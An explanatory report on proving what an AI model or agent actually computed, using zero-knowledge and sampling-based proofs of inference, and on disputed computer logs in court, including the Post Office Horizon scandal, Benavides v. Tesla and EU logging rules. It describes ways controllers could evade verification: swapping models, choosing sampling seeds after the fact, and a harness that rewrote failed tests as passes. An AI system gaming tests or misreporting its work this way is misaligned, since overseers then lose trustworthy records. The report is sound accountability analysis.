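Let p(x) = left(x) × right(x) − result(x). It equals zero at x = 1 because 4 × 2 = 8, and at x = 2 because 5 × 8 = 40. Any polynomial that is zero at both points is a multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2), and here p(x) = 6(x − 1)(x − 2). If the prover reports 41 instead of 40, result(x) becomes 33x − 25 and p(2) is −1, so p is no longer a multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2). A program with a million multiplications needs polynomials of much higher degree, but one divisibility test still covers all of them.

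The verifier tests the equation at one secret point, s. If s = 10, the honest prover's values give 13 × 56 − 296 = 432, which equals 6 × 9 × 8. With the false result, the left side is 423 and the equation fails. A prover who knew s could replace the 6 with 5.875 and pass. A prover who doesn't know s can pass only if s happens to be one of the very few points, out of roughly 2²⁵⁴, where two different polynomials agree.

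Pinocchio therefore begins with a setup step that chooses s and creates two keys. The prover's key contains encoded values computed from s, which the prover can add and scale but cannot read. After running the program, the prover combines them into encoded versions of left(s), right(s), result(s) and the multiplier, which form the core of the proof. The verifier's key allows one multiplication of encoded values, which is enough to test the equation. Further parts of the proof force the prover to use the same intermediate values throughout.

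Anyone who kept s could forge proofs, so a controller should not be the only party running the setup for its own program. Many later proof systems need no secret setup.

### What Pinocchio cost

A Pinocchio proof is 288 bytes whatever the size of the program, and checking one typically took about 10 milliseconds on a single core of a laptop. Parno and colleagues put the chance of successful cheating at roughly 1 in 2¹²⁸. Early general-purpose methods would have needed hundreds to trillions of years to verify even small computations.

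Making the proof was much slower than checking it. In the largest test with polynomials, the ordinary program ran in 12.9 milliseconds and the prover needed almost 12 minutes, about 55,000 times as long. Checking the proof took 12.7 milliseconds, barely less than running the program. Verification was faster than ordinary execution for three of the seven applications. The others made many comparisons or worked on individual bits, operations that take many multiplications in a circuit.

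One of those applications computed a hash of 52 bytes, and its proof took about 16 seconds. A proof that refers to a hashed log entry has to include the hash calculation for that entry. The compiler supported only whole numbers, so it could not have handled the floating-point positions in soid's crash example without changes to the code.

Parno and colleagues point out that proofs can also benefit the prover, because a company can show that a bad result came from the data its client supplied. A carmaker could prove that its program responded as designed to the camera's input, which would direct attention to the camera.

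### Proofs about secret programs

A zero-knowledge proof can cover a calculation with two inputs, one public and one known only to the prover. If the model's weights are the private input, the circuit can hash them and compare the hash with a commitment that the controller published before the crash. The proof then shows that the prover knows weights that match this commitment, and that with them the program turns the logged inputs into the logged decision. The investigator can check this without seeing the weights. Code can also be a private input if the circuit includes an interpreter that runs it.

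In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed using such proofs for public decisions, such as selecting people for tax audits or visas. Publishing the rule for tax audits would help people avoid audits, and publishing the data would expose private finances. Instead, an agency would commit to its rule in advance and accompany each decision with a proof that the committed rule produced it. People could then confirm that the agency had not made up a special rule for them. The proof would not show that the rule was fair or lawful, but a court could order the agency to reveal the rule and use the commitment to check that it was the original.

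Judson and colleagues note that soid's formula for a question about a logged event can also serve as the circuit for a zero-knowledge proof. An investigator could also ask the controller to run the committed program on altered inputs, for example with the other car's signal off, and prove the result. One proof that the car would have stayed still is enough to show that it might have done so. But asking whether the car would always have moved, for every position between 1.0 and 1.5, covers far too many cases to prove individually. The investigator would still need to analyse the code, or the controller would have to prove a more general statement about the code.

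### Language models in 2026

Proving a language model's output is harder than proving the outputs of Pinocchio's test programs. Language models perform far more operations, and some of these, such as the exponentials used to turn scores into probabilities, are hard to express as additions and multiplications. Newer systems often handle such functions with lookup arguments, in which the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

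*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines lookups with the sum-check protocol, which uses random challenges to reduce a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single point. The model first generates its whole reply as usual. The prover then shows that the finished sequence is correct, so the circuit does not have to reproduce the token-by-token generation.

The system proved about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 a minute for Google's more recent Gemma 3. Checking took 1 to 3.7 seconds. Gailly and colleagues report that this is 20 to 60 times as fast as earlier systems, and that spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to up to 1,855 tokens a minute. At 86 tokens a minute, proving a 40-token payment order would take about half a minute, plus any extra time for a long prompt.

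Within months, in August 2026, the company Attestable published faster results for Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter model. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, noze's review of the published numbers, gives a speed of 53 tokens a second on one H100 graphics processor. The proofs were 4 to 8 megabytes and took 157 to 648 milliseconds to check. Xie, Lu and colleagues had reported 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core, or more than 41 hours for a thousand tokens. noze warns that the hardware and models differ too much for the ratio between the two speeds to measure progress.

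Attestable's system accepted up to about 16,000 tokens of context, a sixteenth of what the model can handle, and a long agent session could exceed that limit. By mid-August, the company had not said which proof system it used. In a lawsuit, an opposing expert would need that information to assess whether someone could forge a proof.

*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which uses zkSNARKs, zero-knowledge proofs that are short and need no exchange of messages between prover and verifier. A provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Anthropic says this would expose frauds such as a routing service secretly using another model to save money, or an attacker changing the response before it reaches the user.

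Other designs aim to handle larger models and more kinds of models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes dividing a model's run into small pieces, proving each piece, and merging the proofs until only one remains. The final proof stays the same size however large the model is, and the design extends to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) build proofs from reusable parts, one for each common operation, so a model with a new structure does not need a new proof system.

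### Proving only the disputed run

Slow proofs are a serious problem for a chatbot, whose users expect an answer in seconds, but much less of a problem for an investigator. A court can wait 12 minutes or 41 hours for a proof of the one run that caused harm. The controller could publish a commitment to its program, anchor hashes of each run's inputs and outputs at the time of the run, and make a proof only if someone disputes a run. It would also have to keep the original inputs.

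This plan works only if the proof uses exactly the same calculation as the deployed service. Attestable's system converts the numbers in matrix products to 8-bit integers. If the deployed service used 16-bit floating-point numbers, the proof would be about a slightly different program. Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy in their system, but two versions of a model can be equally accurate overall and still choose different tokens in a particular reply. An honest controller might then be unable to prove a true log entry. It could avoid this by deploying the version used in the proof.

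The proof also has to cover the random choice of tokens. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model samples at a temperature above zero, a provider can claim to have drawn any token that had some chance of appearing. The paper suggests proving the sampling step too, since sampling is a small part of the computation. The seed would have to be fixed beforehand, or a controller could try thousands of seeds after an accident and prove the reply that suited it best.

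### Cheaper checks and weaker guarantees

Full proofs require a lot of computation because the prover performs cryptographic work for every elementary step. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the typical overhead at no less than 1,000 times the original computation. They propose checking a random sample of the steps instead.

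A neural network consists of layers of units, and each unit calculates its value from a weighted sum of values in the layer before. The check works as follows:

1. The provider runs the model and commits to the value of every unit with a hash tree.
2. The verifier picks a random unit in the last layer. The provider reveals its value and the values that feed into it.
3. The verifier recalculates the unit's value using the correct model's weights.
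4. The verifier picks one of the units that fed into it and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input.

Checking isolated units would be less reliable, because the differences between two models tend to appear in the later layers. Checking a path back to the input also ties the output to the question that was asked. The provider's extra work takes milliseconds instead of minutes.

In return, the verifier gets a weaker guarantee. The method is designed to detect a model that behaves very differently from the promised one, but it does not show that every step was correct. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of faking the values for an image classifier and for Llama-2-7B. None escaped detection, though a better attack might. The check also reveals some of the model's internal values, so it is not zero-knowledge. Anchuri and colleagues recommend it where repeated checks or financial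 penalties will deter cheating, but neither helps much when a single decision can be fatal.

They also describe a method for two providers that run the same model and disagree. Like *TAO*, it narrows the dispute to a single step that a referee can compute alone. Each round halves the disputed stretch by comparing the two providers' values at its midpoint, so a billion steps take about 30 rounds. The method identifies the correct answer if at least one provider is honest. If the controller runs both, they can give the same false answer and no dispute will arise.

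Pal and colleagues use hidden test tokens instead. The user inserts three random tokens into a prompt and encrypts everything with a method that lets the provider run the model without reading the text. The user already knows the scores the correct model gives the test tokens. Honest runs differed from these scores by at most 10.9 on the researchers' scale, while even a model given one extra training step differed by at least 471.

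This check is good at detecting when a provider has substituted a different model, but it does not verify the scores for the rest of the prompt. If a provider skips one random token in a 100-token prompt, the check fails to detect it about 97% of the time, because it tests only three tokens. The method protects a user from a provider, but in many investigations the user is the controller, who could run the check honestly and then write a false log.

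### A valid proof of a wrong answer

Even a full proof shows only that a program produced an output, and the program may be wrong. For their second test of soid, for example, Judson and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that asks a series of yes-or-no questions, to estimate people's health risk. The surrounding code calculates each person's body mass index (BMI), weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and passes it to the tree. But the code receives weights in pounds and heights in inches, so the tree gets the wrong BMI.

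A person who weighs 250 pounds and is 70 inches tall has a BMI of about 36, but the code divides 250 by 70² and gets 0.05. The tree treats this as an extremely low BMI and may classify a high-risk patient as low-risk.

A proof of the model alone would show that the tree turns a BMI of 0.05 into "low risk". This is true, so the proof would verify and the fault would go unnoticed. A proof of the whole program would also verify, because the program does turn 250 and 70 into "low risk". Judson and colleagues describe both the tree and the program as correct in themselves. The fault lies in the mismatch between the program and its input data. With the wider proof, the investigator would at least see the original numbers, and someone might notice that 250 is an unlikely weight in kilograms and 70 an impossible height in metres.

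Soid instead lets the investigator ask whether any weight would have led to a "high risk" result, and the solver finds one in about four seconds. If the tree's threshold were a BMI of 30, a person 70 inches tall would have to weigh more than 147,000 pounds to exceed it. Such an implausible weight would lead the investigator to check the units.

A controller could add a test to the circuit that rejects any BMI below 10, and the proof would then cover that test too. But someone would have to think of the problem first, because the proof covers only the requirements written into the circuit.

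### Events outside the circuit

A proof can also be valid when its inputs are false. In the crossroads example, a controller that had committed to the standard car's program could combine it with the edited log to produce a valid proof, even though that program was never in the car. Like rerunning the program, the proof shows that the log and program agree, but it also lets the controller keep the program secret.

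Independent evidence can narrow this gap. If another party signed the input, as the roadside manager in the pedestrian example could, the circuit can check the signature, and the controller can no longer substitute a different message. A proof can also be required before an action takes effect. For example, a bank could refuse any payment order without a proof from the committed program, so no other program could trigger a payment through that bank. A car at a junction could not wait as long as proofs for current language models take, because it has only a fraction of a second to decide.

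Without such a condition, the controller decides which runs to prove. If the log omits a run, an investigator may not know to ask for its proof.

The proof software can also contain mistakes. In 2018 a cryptographer working on Zcash, a digital currency that relies on zero-knowledge proofs, discovered a flaw in a descendant of Pinocchio's method. The flaw would have let someone create counterfeit coins with proofs that verified. A court would therefore need evidence about the proof system as well as the proof.

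Much of a language-model agent's activity happens outside the model, where the harness assembles the prompt, interprets the reply and calls the tools. A DeepProve-style proof covers only the step from prompt to reply. When Dai and colleagues made a harness change failed test results to passes, a proof of the model's next reply would still have verified, because the model did receive the false result. A proof would also have verified when Claude Code's tool altered the model's commands before they ran.

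To cover a whole task, the controller would also have to prove the harness's calculations and link each output to the next input through matching commitments. The controller cannot prove what a tool such as a website or payment service did, because it runs on another company's computers. The investigator would need a proof or signed receipt from that company.

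## Disputed logs in courts and regulation

Courts must decide cases even when nobody kept a proof or a signed receipt. If neither side can show whether a record is accurate, the outcome depends on which side must resolve the doubt under the law. In England that was usually the accused, and hundreds of people were prosecuted based on accounts from the Post Office's Horizon computer system.

### The Post Office and Horizon

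Horizon was an accounting system, not an agent, but its records raised the same questions. The Post Office introduced it in 1999, and Fujitsu ran it. Subpostmasters, self-employed people who ran branches under contract, had to cover any losses they caused. At the end of each accounting period, they counted the branch's cash and stock and compared the total with the balance Horizon calculated. If their total was lower, Horizon showed a shortfall.

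The Post Office prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting based on these shortfalls. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* explains that the Post Office could bring the cases itself, without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service.

A shortfall was the difference between the amount Horizon calculated a branch should hold and the amount it actually held, and a subpostmaster could check only the second amount. The Court of Appeal reviewed 42 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021) and quashed 39. In many of these cases, the prosecutors had never obtained Fujitsu's detailed transaction records and had no proof that money was missing apart from Horizon's figure.

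In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a civil case won by about 550 subpostmasters, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon software had caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. In the early version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look as if the subpostmaster had entered it.

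In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches, and notes from their meeting became evidence in that case. One proposed fix was for Fujitsu to write a correcting entry into each branch's accounts. According to the notes, this could lead to questions about tampering, and news of the bug could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. That autumn, a jury convicted the subpostmaster Seema Misra of theft without hearing about the bug.

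The bugs made Horizon record balances that were false when it wrote them, not altered afterwards. The transactions Fujitsu inserted could misstate who had made them. A hash chain would have exposed neither problem. If every transaction had needed a signature from a key that only the subpostmaster held, Fujitsu could not have inserted one in the subpostmaster's name.

Sir Wyn Williams, the public inquiry's chair, concluded in the first volume of its final report (2025) that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the early system could make errors, but that the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. More than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion by the end of September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New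 action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

### A presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a computer document in an English criminal court to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office's lawyers had called the requirement "somewhat onerous" during the consultation.

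Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it may have malfunctioned. The party relying on the record must then prove that the computer was working correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

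To challenge Horizon, a subpostmaster needed Fujitsu's list of known bugs and its records of remote changes. The Post Office and Fujitsu held this evidence, and subpostmasters often did not know it existed.

The Law Gazette reports that nine experts told the government in 2020 that the presumption was unsafe, partly because it treats a computer as either working or not working. Suppose a system calculates a monthly balance for each of 10,000 branches and wrongly reports a shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. It is right 99.99% of the time but still produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest staff cause 12 real ones a year, half of the shortfalls that reach a prosecutor are false.

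It is less clear how many convictions the old rule would have prevented. Computer Weekly reports that an average of six subpostmasters or staff were convicted each year before Horizon, and that the prosecution rate then rose by 766%. But Horizon and the presumption arrived at almost the same time, so the rise may reflect the legal change, the false shortfalls, or both. Section 69 might also have become a formality, because Fujitsu employees were willing to assure courts that the system worked. The Court of Appeal based its 2021 decision on the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose evidence, which changing the presumption would not have fixed by itself.

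### Reform in 2026

In 2022, a justice minister said the government had no plans to review the presumption, because it applied widely and defendants could rebut it, according to Computer Weekly's *Government has no plans to review controversial court rules on computer evidence*. The next government asked for evidence on reform in January 2025.

In February 2026, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, backed an amendment on computer evidence to the Victims and Courts Bill. In his speech, published in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), he argued that computer evidence is hearsay, a second-hand statement that courts normally treat with caution. The minister Lord Stockwood said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial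 legal presumption on computer evidence*.

The presumption was still in force on 10 March, when Lord Beamish called it an absurdity. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records him asking the government to pursue the issue through the rules for both civil and criminal courts. The civil rules would matter after a crash, since an injured person usually sues in a civil court.

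The scope of any reform is also unsettled. The Ministry of Justice wants to cover software-generated evidence but not evidence "merely captured or recorded by a device", such as photographs. An agent's log can contain both. For example, a car's log can include a camera image of a junction, which is a recording, and the entry "signal = RIGHT", which software inferred from that image. The ministry would also exclude breathalyser readouts, even though software calculates them from sensor data.

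India's parliament took a different approach to bank records in 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Case involving bank records* (2026), the new Bankers' Books Evidence Bill makes a digital record admissible only if nobody made unauthorised changes and either the system was functioning properly or any malfunction did not affect the record's accuracy. A bank officer must sign a certificate. This puts the initial burden on the bank but also lets it vouch for its own system.

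### Crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, was reaching for a phone he had dropped. Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, and the parties disagreed for years about what data from the car still existed.

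According to Electrek (2025), which draws on the trial transcripts and is harshly critical of Tesla, the car sent the company a "collision snapshot" within about three minutes of the crash. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, relaying a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that Autopilot computers at the time normally uploaded their crash data and then marked the car's copy for deletion. Marking a file for deletion frees its space for new data but does not immediately erase the contents, so switching the computer back on could have overwritten what remained.

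Tesla said it could not find the data. The plaintiffs had the car's Autopilot computer and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. He worked on a forensic copy, which reproduces a chip's contents without altering the original, and found the missing data within minutes. He also found the snapshot that the car had sent to Tesla. The Spokesman-Review reports that Tesla later said in court that it had held the data on its servers all along. Tesla called its earlier answer a mistake and said it had not believed the data existed.

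In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) puts Tesla's share of the compensation at more than $42 million, with another $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict supported the plaintiffs' argument that the car was defective, but it was not a finding that Tesla had deliberately hidden evidence.

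Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing among other objections that the evidence suggesting it had hidden or lost data was "highly prejudicial but irrelevant", as Fortune (2025) reports. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the request on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports the jury verdict", according to Fintool's *Tesla Loses $243 Million Autopilot Verdict Appeal* (2026). Despite the article's title, the ruling came from the trial court, and Tesla could still go to a federal appeals court.

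The dispute was mainly about availability (whether an investigator could obtain a record that existed) and completeness (whether the evidence included everything relevant). Without the snapshot, the plaintiffs had only part of the evidence about what the car had done, even if that part was accurate. A hash chain on Tesla's servers would not have helped them, because they could not check a file that Tesla said it did not have.

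If the car had also sent a hash of the snapshot to an outside party, the plaintiffs could have proved immediately that the file existed and later confirmed that Tesla had produced the right one. Instead, their proof depended on the computer surviving the crash, nobody overwriting its memory, and someone with rare skills agreeing to examine it.

### What authentication establishes

Before a US federal court admits a record, the party offering it has to authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party says it is. The Federal Rules of Evidence provide several ways to do this for electronic records:

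| Rule | What the party provides | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | Evidence that describes a process and shows that it produces an accurate result | The record came from that process |
| 902(13) | A qualified person's certificate about the process | The same, usually without a live witness |
| 902(14) | A qualified person's certificate that a copy matches the original, normally because their hashes match | The copy is identical to the original |

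The last two rules took effect in 2017 to save parties the expense of calling a witness to confirm facts that nobody seriously disputes. The other side must receive notice and can challenge the certificate.

A matching hash under Rule 902(14) would show that a forensic copy of a car's memory is the same as the original, which helps to rule out changes made after copying. It cannot show that the car's software wrote true entries or that nobody changed them before the copy was made.

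Rule 902(13) is more confusing because it refers to a process that "produces an accurate result". The official notes to the rule explain that a certificate for a spreadsheet establishes only that the spreadsheet came from the computer, and an opponent may still argue that its contents are unreliable. A certificate could truthfully confirm that a statement of a branch's losses came from Horizon, even if a bug had created the losses. The qualified person who signs the certificate may also work for the controller.

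*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that the wording of Rule 901(b)(9) confuses authentication with reliability. The official who drafts the federal evidence rules has warned that abolishing the rule might make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Federal judges use Rule 702 to test the reliability of expert witnesses, for example by checking whether an opinion rests on enough data and on reliable methods. A party might avoid this test by offering an AI system's output with a Rule 902(13) certificate and no expert, or through a witness who only ran the system. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) proposed a new Rule 707 to apply the expert test to such evidence.

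The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to the law firm Proskauer. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

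In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It wrote a new version that would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would let a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. A party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice. The committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026. Any version of the rule is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

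Whether the draft rule would cover an agent's log may depend on what a party uses the log to prove. If a lawyer offers a car's log entry classifying an object as a cyclist to prove that a cyclist was there, the entry serves as an expert opinion, and the rule would probably apply. If the lawyer offers it only to prove what the car's program concluded, the main question is whether the log accurately records the run.

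The committee also thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Soid's counterfactual questions are meant to approximate cross-examination.

### What European law will require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after sale, and supervise its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must include at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

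Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require a second log writer, an outside checkpoint or a record of the exact program version. Companies must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. By comparison, the jury in *Benavides* reached its verdict more than six years after the crash.

The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Zhao and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. Cars, which appear in this subject's standard examples, fall largely outside Article 12 because the Act leaves their detailed requirements to separate vehicle legislation.

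Two technical standards are meant to explain how to meet the logging duty. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, describes general logging capabilities and a way to organise the information. prEN 18229-1, a European draft, connects logging to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, wrote in early June that neither was final and that the international one had only just reached the final-draft stage. An undated entry in ISO's catalogue lists ISO/IEC 24970 as "under publication", with final production steps that take up to seven weeks.

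The European draft went out for comment in May 2026 with a warning that it may change and should not yet be called a European Standard. The contents list in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes sections on choosing events, storing and protecting logs, and detecting substantial modifications. The draft also incorporates parts of ISO/IEC 24970, so it depends on a European edition of that standard. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists that edition for publication on 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first duties begin.

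If the EU formally recognises a standard under the Act, regulators presume that a system following it meets the requirements the standard covers. A company could therefore have its system presumed capable of adequate logging. A court would still need separate evidence that the log of a particular run was true and complete.

### Presuming against the controller

Some courts have long assumed that withheld evidence would have hurt the party withholding it. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were the finest stones that would fit the setting.

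The argument for treating a controller's unverifiable log in a similar way is that the controller chooses what to record, how to protect it and how long to keep it, usually before the injured person has any connection with the system. The injured person cannot create an independent record afterwards. If the law gives the controller the benefit of the doubt, poor records do it little harm and may protect it, as when a lost log leaves a claim undecidable under Zhao and colleagues' three-verdict rule. Resolving doubt against the controller would give it a reason to adopt inexpensive protections in advance, such as regular anchoring.

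EU law is about to introduce a limited rule of this kind. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Once an injured person has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to prove otherwise. The duty covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it suits a case like the missing Tesla snapshot better than one where the system never wrote a log.

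Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it. If the loss was careless, the judge can do no more than is necessary to repair the harm to the other side's case. The rule does not apply if the parties can recover or replace the evidence. An injured person may struggle to prove intent when the controller holds the records of how the data disappeared.

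Critics of a stronger presumption have four main objections.

The Ministry of Justice points out that computer evidence is common in fraud and sexual offence cases and in very large numbers of driving cases. It also notes that section 69 might cover every text message if Parliament restored it today. Requiring expert proof for all this evidence could slow the courts badly. Under a narrower rule, courts could require more proof only when an opponent identifies a specific reason for doubt or the case depends mainly on one party's system. Fraser, now a Court of Appeal judge, has also argued for flexibility, because the systems that produce evidence are becoming more complex.

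A controller that expects to lose whenever a record is missing has a reason to keep everything, including prompts, camera images and other people's personal information. The law could reduce this incentive by specifying which records a controller must keep and for how long. It would be unfair to presume against a company for deleting data that privacy law required it to delete. But a short retention period shifts some of the risk of missing records to people who discover an injury late.

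A company may reasonably refuse to give its model's weights to a competitor's expert in order to protect trade secrets. A court can instead allow only a neutral expert to examine them, or order the parties to keep evidence confidential. A zero-knowledge proof can sometimes show that a committed program produced an output without revealing the program. Secrecy is therefore a better reason to control how an investigator checks a record than to prevent any check.

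Logs can be lost by accident when storage fails, busy loggers drop entries, or software deletes files by mistake. The Solicitors Journal describes a bug in the computer systems of England's courts and tribunals service that caused evidence to disappear or seem to disappear. If controllers with missing logs faced a presumption they could not rebut, it would penalise these accidents as harshly as deliberate destruction. A controller should be able to rebut the presumption with independent evidence, such as a storage supplier's fault report, a surviving hash or another party's record of the same event.

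The presumption could also be limited to the fact the missing record would have settled. If a car's signal data are missing, a civil court might assume that the other car was not signalling, without assuming that the controller's car was defective or that the missing data caused the crash.

The presumption needs a further limit in criminal cases. The Post Office produced the Horizon records and also brought the prosecutions, so requiring it to prove the records were reliable would protect the people it accused. But if the state prosecutes a carmaker over its own missing log, the presumption would make the carmaker prove its innocence.
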